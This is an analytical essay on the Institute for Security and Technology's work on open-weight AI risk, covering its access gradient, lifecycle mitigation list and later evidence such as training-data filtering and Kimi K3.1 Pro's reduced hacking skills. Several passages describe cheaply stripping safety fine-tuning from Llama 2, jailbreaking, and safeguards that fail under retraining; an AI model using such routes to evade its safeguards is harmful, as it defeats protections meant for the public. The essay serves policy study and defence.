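# The Institute for Security and Technology's work on reducing the risks of open-weight AI models, from 2024 on

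## Degrees of access to an AI model, and the question IST took up in 2024

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a US nonprofit think tank that works on the security problems new technologies create. Since 2023, part of its work has dealt with open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Meta and Mistral have released such models, while OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their leading models on their own servers. IST first studied how a model's risks change as outsiders gain access to more of its parts. In 2024 it turned to what developers and governments could do about those risks.

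### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. IST's first study of the subject, *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer 2023), uses a narrower definition that also requires high performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly until the two are close. Training is expensive, but running the finished model costs far less, so a person who has the weights and the code to run them has, for practical purposes, the model.

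Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behaviour. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. It takes much less data and computing power than the original training, and it works just as well for teaching a model to stop refusing those requests.

Many developers keep the weights private and offer access through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests and receive its output. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, cap the number of requests, keep logs and close accounts.

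When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over changes to the model, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune their own copy. In October 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety fine-tuning from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a Meta chat model, for less than $200. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. It can trace a harmful output to an account when the model runs on its own servers, but a downloaded copy runs on someone else's machine and sends the developer no record of its use.

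Third, the developer loses the power to withdraw the model. If a new danger comes to light, a developer can cut off API access for one user or for everyone, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Meta found this out in early 2023. It offered its first LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, and the weights leaked online within about a week of the first applications. A developer that discovers a bias in a published model can release a corrected version, but it cannot find the people still running the old one or make them switch.

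### IST's 2023 study of access

IST's *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020) recounts that the organization began around 2016 as Technology for Global Security, a group of national security professionals and California entrepreneurs, and took its present name in July 2020. Philip Reiner, its co-founder and chief executive, was previously senior director for South Asia on President Obama's National Security Council staff. IST also runs a task force on ransomware and projects on AI in nuclear command systems and on export controls for AI chips. It usually brings company staff, researchers and policy people together for closed-door discussions, then publishes the results.

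Zoë Brammer, the author of the 2023 access report, and her IST colleagues spent six months researching it. They interviewed experts, sent a survey to AI labs, think tanks, governments and universities, and held a series of working group meetings. The report names fifteen contributors, and others chose to stay anonymous.

The group soon gave up on sorting models into "open" and "closed". A model's parts include its architecture (the code that sets out its structure), its weights and the code for training and running it, and a developer can share any combination of them with any set of people. Companies also use the word "open" loosely. Meta, for example, called Llama 2 open source although the model's licence placed special terms on the largest companies. Brammer instead set out a seven-level scale, the access gradient, which builds on earlier work by the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman.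 The right-hand column below gives the report's rating for one kind of risk, malicious use.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Risk of malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Low |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description, sometimes with details of the training | Low |
| 2. Query API access | The model's outputs, through the developer's servers | Low-medium |
| 3. Modular API access | Outputs and some view of the model's components or training, still through the developer's servers | Medium |
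| 4. Gated downloadable access | A copy of the model, often with some parts missing, after an application or registration | Medium-high |
| 5. Non-gated downloadable access | The same, with no registration | Medium-high |
| 6. Fully open access | A free copy of every component, weights included | High |

Open-weight models do not quite fit this scale, and in practice they span levels 5 and 6. Brammer writes that at the two downloadable levels developers typically withhold something, such as the training data or the weights. The difference between these matters for misuse, because a model without its weights is closer to a blueprint. At the top of the scale, her examples of fully open models include Mistral 7B, whose weights are free to download but whose training data Mistral never published.

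Brammer concedes that the scale is "necessarily reductive" and that it leaves out timing. It doesn't capture staged releases, such as OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. The versions grew from 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) to 1.5 billion, and OpenAI spaced them out so that researchers could study each one before the next arrived.

### Six kinds of risk

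Against the seven levels the working group set six categories of risk:

- Fueling a race to the bottom: competing developers cut corners on safety, security and ethics to get to market first.
- Malicious use: people deliberately use a model to harm individuals, groups or society.
- Capability overhang: a model turns out to have abilities that its developers did not foresee.
- Compliance failure: developers or users do not keep to safety procedures, checks or legal requirements.
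- Taking the human out of the loop: a model makes decisions and acts on them without a person checking.
- Reinforcing bias: flawed data or design leads a model to entrench existing prejudice and inequality.

The group rated six categories of risk from low to high at each of seven levels of access. It found that potential harm generally rises with access, though not at every step, and it gave a fully open model the highest rating in five of the six categories. It rated the risk of capability overhang slightly higher for a published paper than for an API, because a developer that runs the model itself can watch for surprises. For its rating of a race to the bottom, the group assumed that the winner takes the whole market.

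The risk of bias does not follow this pattern. The group rated it high for query API access and only medium for full openness, partly because a service like ChatGPT spreads any bias to a huge number of users, while outsiders can inspect an open model and find the bias.

The row for malicious use matters most for what IST did next. The rating starts low because an attacker who has nothing, or only a research paper, would have to build or reconstruct the model, which takes money and expertise. With a query API, the attacker can try jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past the safeguards. Modular access shows more of how the model works, which makes it easier to copy. The rating rises to medium-high once the attacker has the components. Registration gives the developer some information about who downloaded them, but Brammer thought it was a weak barrier, partly because gated models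 leak, and she gave levels 4 and 5 the same rating.

Her evidence for the last step, to high, is the $200 experiment on Llama 2, which Jeffrey Ladish, a member of the working group, co-authored. The experiment is good evidence that safety fine-tuning does not survive the release of weights. It is weaker evidence for the line between level 6 and the levels just below, because Llama 2 was itself a gated model. Meta made people request it and accept a licence, but someone who has registered for a set of weights can strip out the safeguards as cheaply as someone who has not. The big step in risk comes wherever the weights leave the developer's servers. The experiment also did not measure harm. Gade and colleagues showed that a model's refusals can be removed cheaply, which leaves open how much damage a person could then do with a model of that ability.

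### How far to trust the ratings

All 42 ratings are expert judgements. Brammer acknowledges that not every conclusion comes from existing research or data, and that the group's collective opinion filled the gaps. She knew of no study that had identified taking the human out of the loop as an outcome, so that whole row is the members' best estimate. Nobody attached a probability or a count of incidents to "low" or "high", so a reader can use the ratings to rank levels of access but not to work out how much worse one is than another.

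The group also treated unknowns as amplifying risk. That is a defensible rule for a security organisation, but it raises ratings where the evidence is thinnest. Much was unknown. "We really don't know what models a year from now will be capable of," Ladish said in IST's announcement of the study, *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023).

The matrix covers only risks. Brammer separately discusses the benefits of openness, which lets outside researchers check a model and reproduce results, and lets smaller companies compete with a handful of rich ones. She argues that developers can secure much of this with more limited forms of access. She adds that the benefits take time and effort from many parties, while a single actor or a small group can do the harm, and that some risks cannot be reversed once a model is released. The last point is the strongest,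 and it holds even if one disagrees with the individual ratings.

### The second phase

The 2023 study mostly described a problem. When IST published it on December 13, Reiner called it the beginning of a larger effort to outline technical and political solutions. In October, President Biden had already ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to report on models with widely available weights.

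The money came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds AI and data projects and had already supported the first study. A week after that study appeared, the foundation listed $400,000 for IST in *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023). The stated purpose was to speed up coordination on "the risks of open-source AI". IST announced the support on February 12, 2024, in *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024). IST planned to gather reactions to the matrix first, and then perhaps look at voluntary and regulatory approaches, technical safeguards and industry standards for levels of access.

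By then the second phase was already under way. The working group had met in January, according to *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), the report that came out of this phase in June. IST had concluded that policymakers and regulators needed strategies for reducing the risks it had mapped. The experts it consulted repeatedly said that, besides a list of measures, policymakers needed a basic understanding of how AI works and, more importantly, of the goals that any measure should serve. Louie Kangeter, then an AI policy associate at IST, therefore opened the report with guiding principles before sorting measures by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. He covered only malicious use and left the other five risk categories for later.

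It is hard to tell how broad the group behind this second report was. Kangeter thanks five contributors by name, including Brammer and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who also worked at IST. The other three, Chloe Autio, Vaishnavi J and Ladish, had contributed in 2023, and Autio was an adjunct adviser to the institute. The remaining twelve contributors named in 2023 do not appear, though some may be among the members who again preferred not to be named. Both reports state that members do not necessarily endorse everything in them. Outsiders cannot know which lab or researcher backed which measure, so the recommendations are best read as IST's own, drawn up with expert help.

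The project soon changed its name. It was still the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative at its launch webinar, *AI Risk Busters* (2024), on June 17, 2024. By December, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) were thanking an "AI Risk Reduction" working group in *Navigating AI Compliance*, their paper on compliance failure. On an archive page for the *AI Risk Reduction Initiative*, IST describes the work as a study of "increased access" to foundation models, but the initiative's main page no longer uses that phrase. The subject changed too. When the McGovern Foundation renewed its support in March 2025, IST said in *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST's AI Risk Reduction* (2025) that the next phase would deal with AI systems that take humans out of decisions.

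## Upstream and downstream: the seven-stage framework and its list of measures

The 2024 lifecycle report sorts risks and countermeasures by whether they belong to a model's development (upstream) or to its release and use (downstream). Brammer had used these terms in 2023, but only to describe where a risk comes from. In the second phase, the working group also applied them to countermeasures, and Kangeter combined this classification with a seven-stage account of a model's lifecycle.

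### Where a risk arises and where a measure applies

An upstream risk arises from a model's training and development. Kangeter's examples are a race to the bottom and capability overhang. A downstream risk arises from how people interact with a model. His examples are malicious use and taking the human out of the loop. Brammer had added, as a rule of thumb, that upstream risks usually build up because a developer fails to do something, such as enforce safety mechanisms, while downstream risks usually come from something a user does, such as fine-tuning a model for a harmful purpose.

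A mitigation is a measure that makes a risk less likely or less damaging. Upstream mitigations target the model's development and training before deployment. Downstream mitigations target its release, fine-tuning by third parties, the applications people build on it and how users interact with it.

Malicious use shows why the two distinctions must be kept separate. The risk is downstream because the harm comes from a user, but a developer can reduce it before the model has any users, for instance by paying testers to try to get dangerous help from the model and then fixing the problems they find. Assuming that a downstream risk needs a downstream remedy would leave the whole problem to app makers and the police. One member of the working group warned about this confusion. The others agreed that the terms needed care but thought the extra precision would lead to better-targeted measures.

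Some other work on AI regulation uses "upstream" and "downstream" differently. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) uses "upstream developer" for the company that builds the original model and "downstream developer" for a company that modifies it. To "regulate upstream" then means requiring the original developer to reduce the risks of later modifications.

The working group liked the framing because it offered a simple way to tell policymakers what an intervention would do and what it might achieve. Members also considered it an objective, technical basis for recommendations that emotion and personal bias were less likely to distort.

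The claim to objectivity is doubtful. Brammer had classed the risk of taking the human out of the loop as both upstream and downstream, because it depends on both the developer's design and what users do with the model. Kangeter lists it as downstream and doesn't explain the change. A race to the bottom also fits poorly under risks "inherent to a model itself", since it concerns how companies compete. Kangeter concedes that the framing is reductive, much like the division into open and closed models that IST had rejected in 2023, but he thinks it is useful for finding where to intervene.

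The group's other reason was legal. Negligence law generally holds people responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen but did not take reasonable care to prevent. Members noted that, unless liability rules change, questions could arise about which harms a developer should foresee when it releases an open model. They thought focusing on upstream risks might help identify those harms and so clarify the developer's duty of care.

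That argument works best for flaws in the model itself. With malicious use, someone else commits the harmful act, and we can't tell whether the developer should have expected it just by classifying the risk as downstream. Published research may be better evidence. After the $200 experiment on Llama 2, a developer could hardly argue that nobody foresaw users removing safeguards.

### Five principles

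Before he turns to particular measures, Kangeter sets out five principles that came from the working group's discussions:

- Balancing innovation and risk aversion: developers should find and reduce risks without giving up more innovation than they must. This rules out releasing a model with no assessment of its dangers, and it equally rules out restrictions that ignore what they cost.
- Shared responsibility: policymakers, developers, users and civil society all have a part to play, so no measure should leave the whole job to one of them.
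- Commitment to accuracy: models should give reliable, factual information. Kangeter rules out censorship and the altering of facts to make an answer more agreeable.
- Practicable regulation: regulators should work with technical experts and should not demand what is technically impossible.
- Adaptable and continuous oversight: regulators should collect data on how their rules work and revise them regularly. This rules out a standard that they write once and then leave alone.

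Most of these principles are broad enough that few people would object to them, and Kangeter doesn't say which should take priority when two conflict. Accuracy is especially hard to apply, because a correct answer to a question about sabotaging a water plant is also harmful, and the principle doesn't settle whether training a model to withhold it counts as censorship. Kangeter also doesn't name any measure that the group dropped because it broke a principle, so it is hard to tell how much the principles shaped the list.

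### Five areas of malicious use

Kangeter divides malicious use into five areas taken from the 2023 study: fraud and other crime, disinformation that undermines elections and social cohesion, human rights abuses by authoritarian states, disruption of critical infrastructure, and conflict between states.

For each area, Kangeter describes how people did this kind of harm before AI and how they use AI for it now, then gives an outlook. He reasons that criminals and governments fit new tools into old habits, so the history of a crime helps to predict what AI will change. For fraud, he goes from Ponzi schemes and telemarketing to a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used deepfakes to pose as the company's chief financial officer. He expects criminals to use AI to comb through people's social media and other personal data, then write each victim a tailored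 message, but he warns that such forecasts are uncertain.

This prediction has held up well. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a later experiment with 7,700 participants, researchers started with people's email addresses, gathered personal information through web searches and had a language model write each person a tailored email. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones written by either a human or a model, and tailoring them cost very little. The experiment measured clicks rather than stolen money, but it tested the step that Kangeter had predicted.

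Some of Kangeter's figures for the present are weaker. He writes that AI-generated phishing has surged and cites a 1,265 percent increase in malicious phishing emails since the fourth quarter of 2022. The number comes from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells protection against phishing, and it counts all malicious phishing messages, not only those written by AI. SlashNext's chief executive linked the rise to ChatGPT because of the timing, saying it was no coincidence. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) pointed out that the company did not disclose how many emails it had analysed, so an outsider can't tell how much of the rise reflects a change in what it was scanning. Later in his report, Kangeter writes without a source that "AI-powered phishing" grew by over 1,200 percent in 2023. If this is the same figure, he has misreported an increase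 in all phishing as an increase in phishing by AI.

He also cites a 1,530 percent rise in deepfake fraud in the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2023, which he takes from a research group on organised crime. The figure originally comes from Sumsub's *APAC Deepfake Incidents Surge 1530% in the Past Year* (2023), a press release from a company that sells identity verification. Deepfakes were rare enough in 2022 that even an increase this large could mean a modest number of cases. Both companies see a lot of fraud, and their figures may be right, but they have an interest in alarming numbers, and neither figure measures how much harm AI added.

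Many of the cases also have little to do with foundation models. Kangeter describes face-recognition cameras that track Uyghurs in China, a Turkish drone that reportedly attacked retreating fighters in Libya without human control, and predictive policing software whose forecasts, according to one analysis, came true less than half a percent of the time. These cases raise real concerns about AI in general, but they are little help in judging how much risk a downloadable language model adds.

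Kangeter's clearest case of language-model misuse involved a closed model. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that groups based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write social media comments and invent fake profiles, though they struggled to attract genuine engagement. Kangeter fairly concludes that the maker of an open model couldn't have caught and stopped them. He doesn't identify an open-weight model in any of his current cases, so his argument about openness rests on the developer's lost ability to catch and stop misuse, rather than on recorded harm.

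The five areas omit biological and chemical weapons. This is a serious gap in a study of misuse, because these weapons are among the main reasons people worry about publishing the weights of very capable models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* includes biosecurity, alongside disinformation and cybersecurity, in its survey of seven commonly described ways to misuse open models. A state's weapons programme could perhaps fit under "state conflict", but Kangeter's chapter on that subject deals with drones, hacking and propaganda. He gives no reason for the omission. The most likely one is that he adopted the 2023 categories without reconsidering them.

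### Seven stages and 24 entries

The lifecycle framework divides a model's life into seven stages, and Kangeter lists measures for each. He labels the measures as policy (rules and incentives) or technical (changes to the systems themselves). By his definitions, the first three stages are upstream and the other four are downstream. In the table, "again" marks a measure that appeared at an earlier stage.

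| Stage | Work at this stage | Policy measures | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | Gathering data and cleaning it for training | Disclosure by large labs of where their datasets come from | Checking data and removing suspicious items; privacy-preserving techniques |
| Model architecture | Choosing the algorithms and the structure of the network | Roundtables for verified researchers; security standards against theft; cash, computing power or grants for joint work on secure development; legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Privacy-preserving techniques (again) |
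| Training and evaluation | Teaching the model and testing it on new data | Regular security audits and penetration tests; bug bounties; whistleblower protection (again) | Red teaming |
| Deployment | Putting the model into service, including servers and APIs | Whistleblower protection (again) | Continuous monitoring for intrusion and misuse; anomaly detection within the model architecture |
| Application | Building products that use the model | Human oversight, especially in high-risk uses | Limits on what app makers may build; red teaming (again) |
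| User interaction | Designing the interfaces people use | Prosecution of criminal users under existing law | None |
| Ongoing monitoring and maintenance | Tracking performance, fixing problems and updating the model | Channels for reporting misuse; publicity for these channels; confidentiality and protection for people who report; regular review of the channels | Continuous monitoring (again) |

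The list has 24 entries, 15 of them policy measures and nine technical. Whistleblower protection appears three times, and privacy-preserving techniques, red teaming and continuous monitoring appear twice each, which leaves 19 distinct measures. Even 19 is a high count, since the four policy entries at the last stage describe parts of a single reporting system.

Several of these measures come from computer security. In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into a system to find its weak points. A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who find flaws. In red teaming, which is broader, testers act as attackers and look for ways to misuse the model so that the developer can strengthen it. The privacy-preserving techniques include federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its owners, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint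 result without showing one another their data.

Kangeter gives each entry a one-sentence reason and tags it with the areas of malicious use it may help against. For prosecution, he argues that existing law lets the authorities act without waiting for legislators to write new rules for AI. His reason for human oversight is that an application should not be able to carry out a harmful action by itself.

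Surprisingly few of the upstream measures address what a malicious user could do with the finished model. Removing suspicious data protects the model from sabotage during training, privacy techniques protect the people whose data it was trained on, and security standards and audits protect the developer from theft and intrusion. These measures are sensible, but a company could adopt them all and still produce a model that writes convincing phishing emails. Red teaming addresses misuse most directly. The list omits training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which developers were already doing in 2023.

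The list does not estimate the effect or cost of any measure, so a policymaker with a limited budget could not use it to choose between whistleblower rewards and red teaming. Such estimates are hard to produce, but even rough ones would help. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues studied how effective experts thought various measures would be. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) instead builds its catalogue from organisations' responses to real AI incidents, on the grounds that practice is a firmer basis than published frameworks. IST later adopted part of this approach. In its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), a submission to the US standards agency, it proposed that organisations track which measures against misuse fail and why.

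### Measures in odd places, and one that is missing

Kangeter writes that an effective mitigation must be specific to the relevant step in the lifecycle and narrowly tailored to it, but several of his own entries don't meet that standard. He defines model architecture as the choice of algorithms and network structure, yet the policy measures he lists there are roundtables, security standards, grants and whistleblower protection, which have little to do with network structure. The only measure that mentions architecture by name, anomaly detection, is listed under deployment. The user interaction stage is meant to cover interface design, but its only entry is the prosecution of criminals.

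The summary and the list don't quite match either. In the summary, Kangeter gives incentives for ethical data collection and the development of secure model architectures as examples of what the framework produced. The list has no incentives for data collection, and the closest it comes to a secure architecture is anomaly detection.

One problem is that some good measures don't belong to a single stage. An employee may need protection for reporting misconduct at any point in a model's life, which is presumably why the whistleblower entry recurs. Saeri, George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, met a similar problem on a larger scale. They collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks and tried several ways of sorting them, using Kangeter's report as their example of sorting by lifecycle. They started with the scheme that fitted the most measures, which combined lifecycle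 stages with a division between technical and human targets. After three rounds of revision, they had four broad categories. One of these, governance and oversight, covers how an organisation runs itself. It took in 30 percent of the measures and has a place for whistleblowers. The lifecycle is a reasonable starting point for such a list, but the list also needs a category for measures that apply throughout.

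The most important omission from Kangeter's list is any measure that helps a developer decide whether to publish the weights, when, or to whom, although his definition of downstream mitigations begins with measures that target a model's release. He describes deployment in terms of servers and APIs, which fits a model that the developer runs itself. His definition also names fine-tuning by third parties, but the framework has no stage for it and the list has no measure aimed at it. Brammer had ended the 2023 study by naming structured access (opening a model up step by step), rate limits and gating as ways to reduce harm, and had promised that the next phase would work out which mechanisms were most effective. Kangeter's list includes none of these three measures. Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, have separate headings for staged deployment and for access management.

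Where no effective measure exists, Kangeter advises against adding "superficial or redundant" ones, because they would weaken the recommendations and conflict with the principles. This could explain why the list omits gating, which Brammer had thought a weak barrier, but not why it omits a decision to withhold the weights. By IST's own 2023 ratings, keeping a model behind an API should reduce the risk of malicious use more than most of the listed measures. The list also repeats itself five times, which seems inconsistent with the advice against redundancy.

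A better explanation is how he set up the task. Kangeter wanted measures for models at any point on the scale of openness, instead of separate strategies for open and closed ones. This treats openness as a fixed property of the model, when it is a choice the developer makes. He discusses how openness changes what the measures can do, and recommends concentrating on upstream measures when a model is open. But none of the 24 entries covers whether a developer should release its weights in the first place.

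## Which measures still work once the weights are public

For open models, Kangeter recommends concentrating on the stages before release. He reasons that limits on use "may be less effective" when a model is widely distributed, because no central party can enforce them. He would rely instead on responsible data collection, red teaming before deployment, and transparency during development. He never sets the argument out step by step, but it comes to this:

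1. Measures that apply at release or later need someone who controls how people use the model.
2. Publishing the weights ends the developer's control.
3. Measures applied during development are built into the model, so every copy carries them.
4. For open models, developers and regulators should therefore put most of their effort into development.

Most downstream measures, such as monitoring, account closures and limits on applications, need an operator who can see what users do and stop them. Criminal law and hotlines for reporting fraud don't need one.

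The second step holds for the developer, though others may still have some control. When a company uses an open model through a hosting service, the host can keep logs and close accounts, much as the developer could. That helps with careless or opportunistic users, but a determined criminal will run a private copy. Licence terms don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's open models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

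### The same fraud through an API and on downloaded weights

Suppose a gang wants to steal people's savings by email. It uses a language model to read what each target has posted online, write a message that appears to come from the target's bank, and answer anyone who replies.

To use a model through an API, the gang needs an account and a way to pay. The model may refuse some requests, the developer's filters may catch others, and thousands of similar messages from one account may attract attention. The developer can then close the account, look for others that behave the same way and keep the logs for the police. These measures can fail, because the gang can open new accounts and a bank's marketing department might ask for a very similar email. But they give the developer several chances to notice the misuse, and they make the gang spend time and money.

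With downloaded weights, the gang needs a suitable computer but no account with the developer. If the model refuses to help, someone can cheaply remove the refusals, as in the Llama 2 experiment. The developer has no logs and will probably never hear of the fraud. Even if the police tell the developer, it can't withdraw the gang's copy. The remaining obstacles are the email provider's spam filter, the bank's checks on unusual payments, the victim's own suspicion and the police. All of these work equally well against a gang that uses an API, and only the police appear on IST's list.

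The example supports the first two steps of the argument, but it also shows how little an upstream measure can do about this kind of crime. Red teaming would reveal that the model can write convincing fake bank messages. The developer could then train it to refuse, but the gang can undo that training. The developer also cannot leave the skill out of the model, because writing a persuasive fake letter takes the same ability as writing a real one.

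For contrast, Kangeter cites the foreign influence operations that OpenAI acted against in May 2024. Everything the operators did with OpenAI's models, including making cartoons and debugging code, passed through the company's servers, so OpenAI could identify them and cut off their access.

The case shows that control can work, but not how much harm it prevented. The operations had found little audience anyway, and OpenAI could not stop the operators from switching to a model they could download. The more lasting benefit may have been that OpenAI could tell the public what the groups had been doing. Nobody can collect such evidence about private copies of an open model. That makes the lack of open-weight cases in Kangeter's report hard to interpret, since misuse of open models would be harder to find even if it were common.

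### What release does to each measure

Kangeter says that use restrictions become harder to enforce as openness increases and that responsible data collection matters at every level of openness. He doesn't discuss how openness affects each of the other measures on his list. The table below covers this for all 19 distinct measures.

| After the weights are public | Measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
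| Keep at least some effect | Disclosure of data sources; data checks; privacy-preserving techniques; red teaming; bug bounties; security audits and penetration tests; researcher roundtables; grants for secure development | The developer can do the work before release |
| Fail or lose most of their force | Continuous monitoring; anomaly detection; limits on what app makers may build; human oversight of applications; security standards against theft | They need an operator who watches the model, restricts it or keeps it secret |
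| Never depended on the developer's control | Prosecution; whistleblower protection; channels for reporting misuse, with their publicity, confidentiality and regular review | They work through the law and through people who come forward |

Some of these placements are debatable. A law can require a hospital to keep a doctor in charge of an AI system, whoever made the model, but a criminal who builds his own application will leave out the human check. Standards against theft protect a model only until its release, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. A bug bounty can continue after publication, but a fix will reach only the people who install the next version.

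The first row is the longest, but few of its measures hinder someone who misuses the finished model, so it supports Kangeter's advice less than its length suggests. The main exception is red teaming, which only finds problems. Its value for an open model depends on whether the developer can make lasting fixes.

### Whether safeguards stay in the model

The argument is weakest here because Kangeter treats upstream measures as one group, even though a safeguard that hides information is very different from one that keeps the model from acquiring it. Some of the developer's safeguards last only until someone retrains a copy of the model. Refusals are especially fragile, because a model trained to refuse a question may still contain the information needed to answer it.

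Researchers have begun to test the second kind in serious experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could durably keep knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full data and others on data from which they had removed documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

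A keyword search first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of those in the main phase of training. In a milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

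The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, which kept them from guessing by comparing the options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps at most. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. They also still lacked the knowledge after ordinary training on Wikipedia articles, which quickly weakened the alternative safeguard in the study. This matters for open models because honest users often retrain them and can damage a safeguard without meaning to.

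These results are the best support for Kangeter's advice, but they have limits. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run a short attack could also run a longer one. They expect finding good training material to be harder, since the questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies along with a question. A second safeguard helped with that, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the texts. The models were also small, and a multiple-choice test is very different from a test of whether someone could build a weapon.

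Filtering is also limited in which dangers it can address. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails to prevent general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering could help against biological weapons, which Kangeter left out of his five areas, but would do little about fraud and disinformation, which he included.

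IST came close to recommending this kind of filtering. Kangeter's list includes removing "anomalous or suspicious" data, chiefly to protect the model's integrity. Elsewhere he writes that training data should be free of malicious content so that it does not enable malicious use. He doesn't propose a measure for removing knowledge that is accurate but dangerous.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company and leading developer of open models, tried something similar on a far larger scale. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by November 4. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at attacking software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the skill to security material in the model's general training data and to security exercises among its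 training tasks. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the cuts. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted a task as solved only if the model could run code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

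| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Few developers publish a comparison like this, but the scores don't measure how much of the lost skill further training would bring back.

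The effect was probably so much smaller than in the biology experiment for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts came after the first and longest phase of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Second, attacking software relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove if it wants a first-rate coding model.

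An attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful can download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test. One company's restraint lowers the marginal risk of its own release but does little to protect the public unless other developers do the same.

### Making release depend on a risk assessment

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, start with how far to open a model, a decision that IST's list leaves out. They propose tiered release, in which the developer opens a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment justifies. A model with modest abilities could be released freely, while a more capable one would stay restricted until there was credible evidence that its developer could manage the risks. Restricting access to the weights avoids the weakness in Kangeter's argument, because people can't retrain a model they can't download.

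Tiered release needs common standards, but Özcan and colleagues found none in 2025, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models only partly filled this gap. It acknowledged that open models are difficult to monitor after release and encouraged developers to focus on safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models. IST's advice is similar and leaves the same gap.

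It is also hard to decide what test results should count as a pass. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model well below the best closed models. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two organizations concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

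K3 looks acceptable when compared with closed models, but it may not when judged by what it could do to a small business. Moonshot uses closed models as its standard. It says that it does not want open models to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule is clear, but it lets open models become more dangerous whenever closed ones do. An absolute limit would avoid that, though someone would have to decide where to set it and persuade developers in several countries to accept it.

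### The case that openness makes AI safer

Other researchers reject the idea that openness is mainly a source of risk. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 specialists to discuss safety and open models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) argues that openness can improve safety, because outsiders can examine a model, build their own protections and adapt them to different languages and cultures. It adds that safety depends at least as much on the whole system around a model as on the model itself. A company that runs an open model can choose its own content filters, and no supplier can change the model without warning.

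They also draw on the history of computer security. Officials at the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, have written that most security specialists think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get hold of such tools anyway. Moonshot similarly argues that an open model such as K3.1 Pro lets people check old software that rarely gets a security review.

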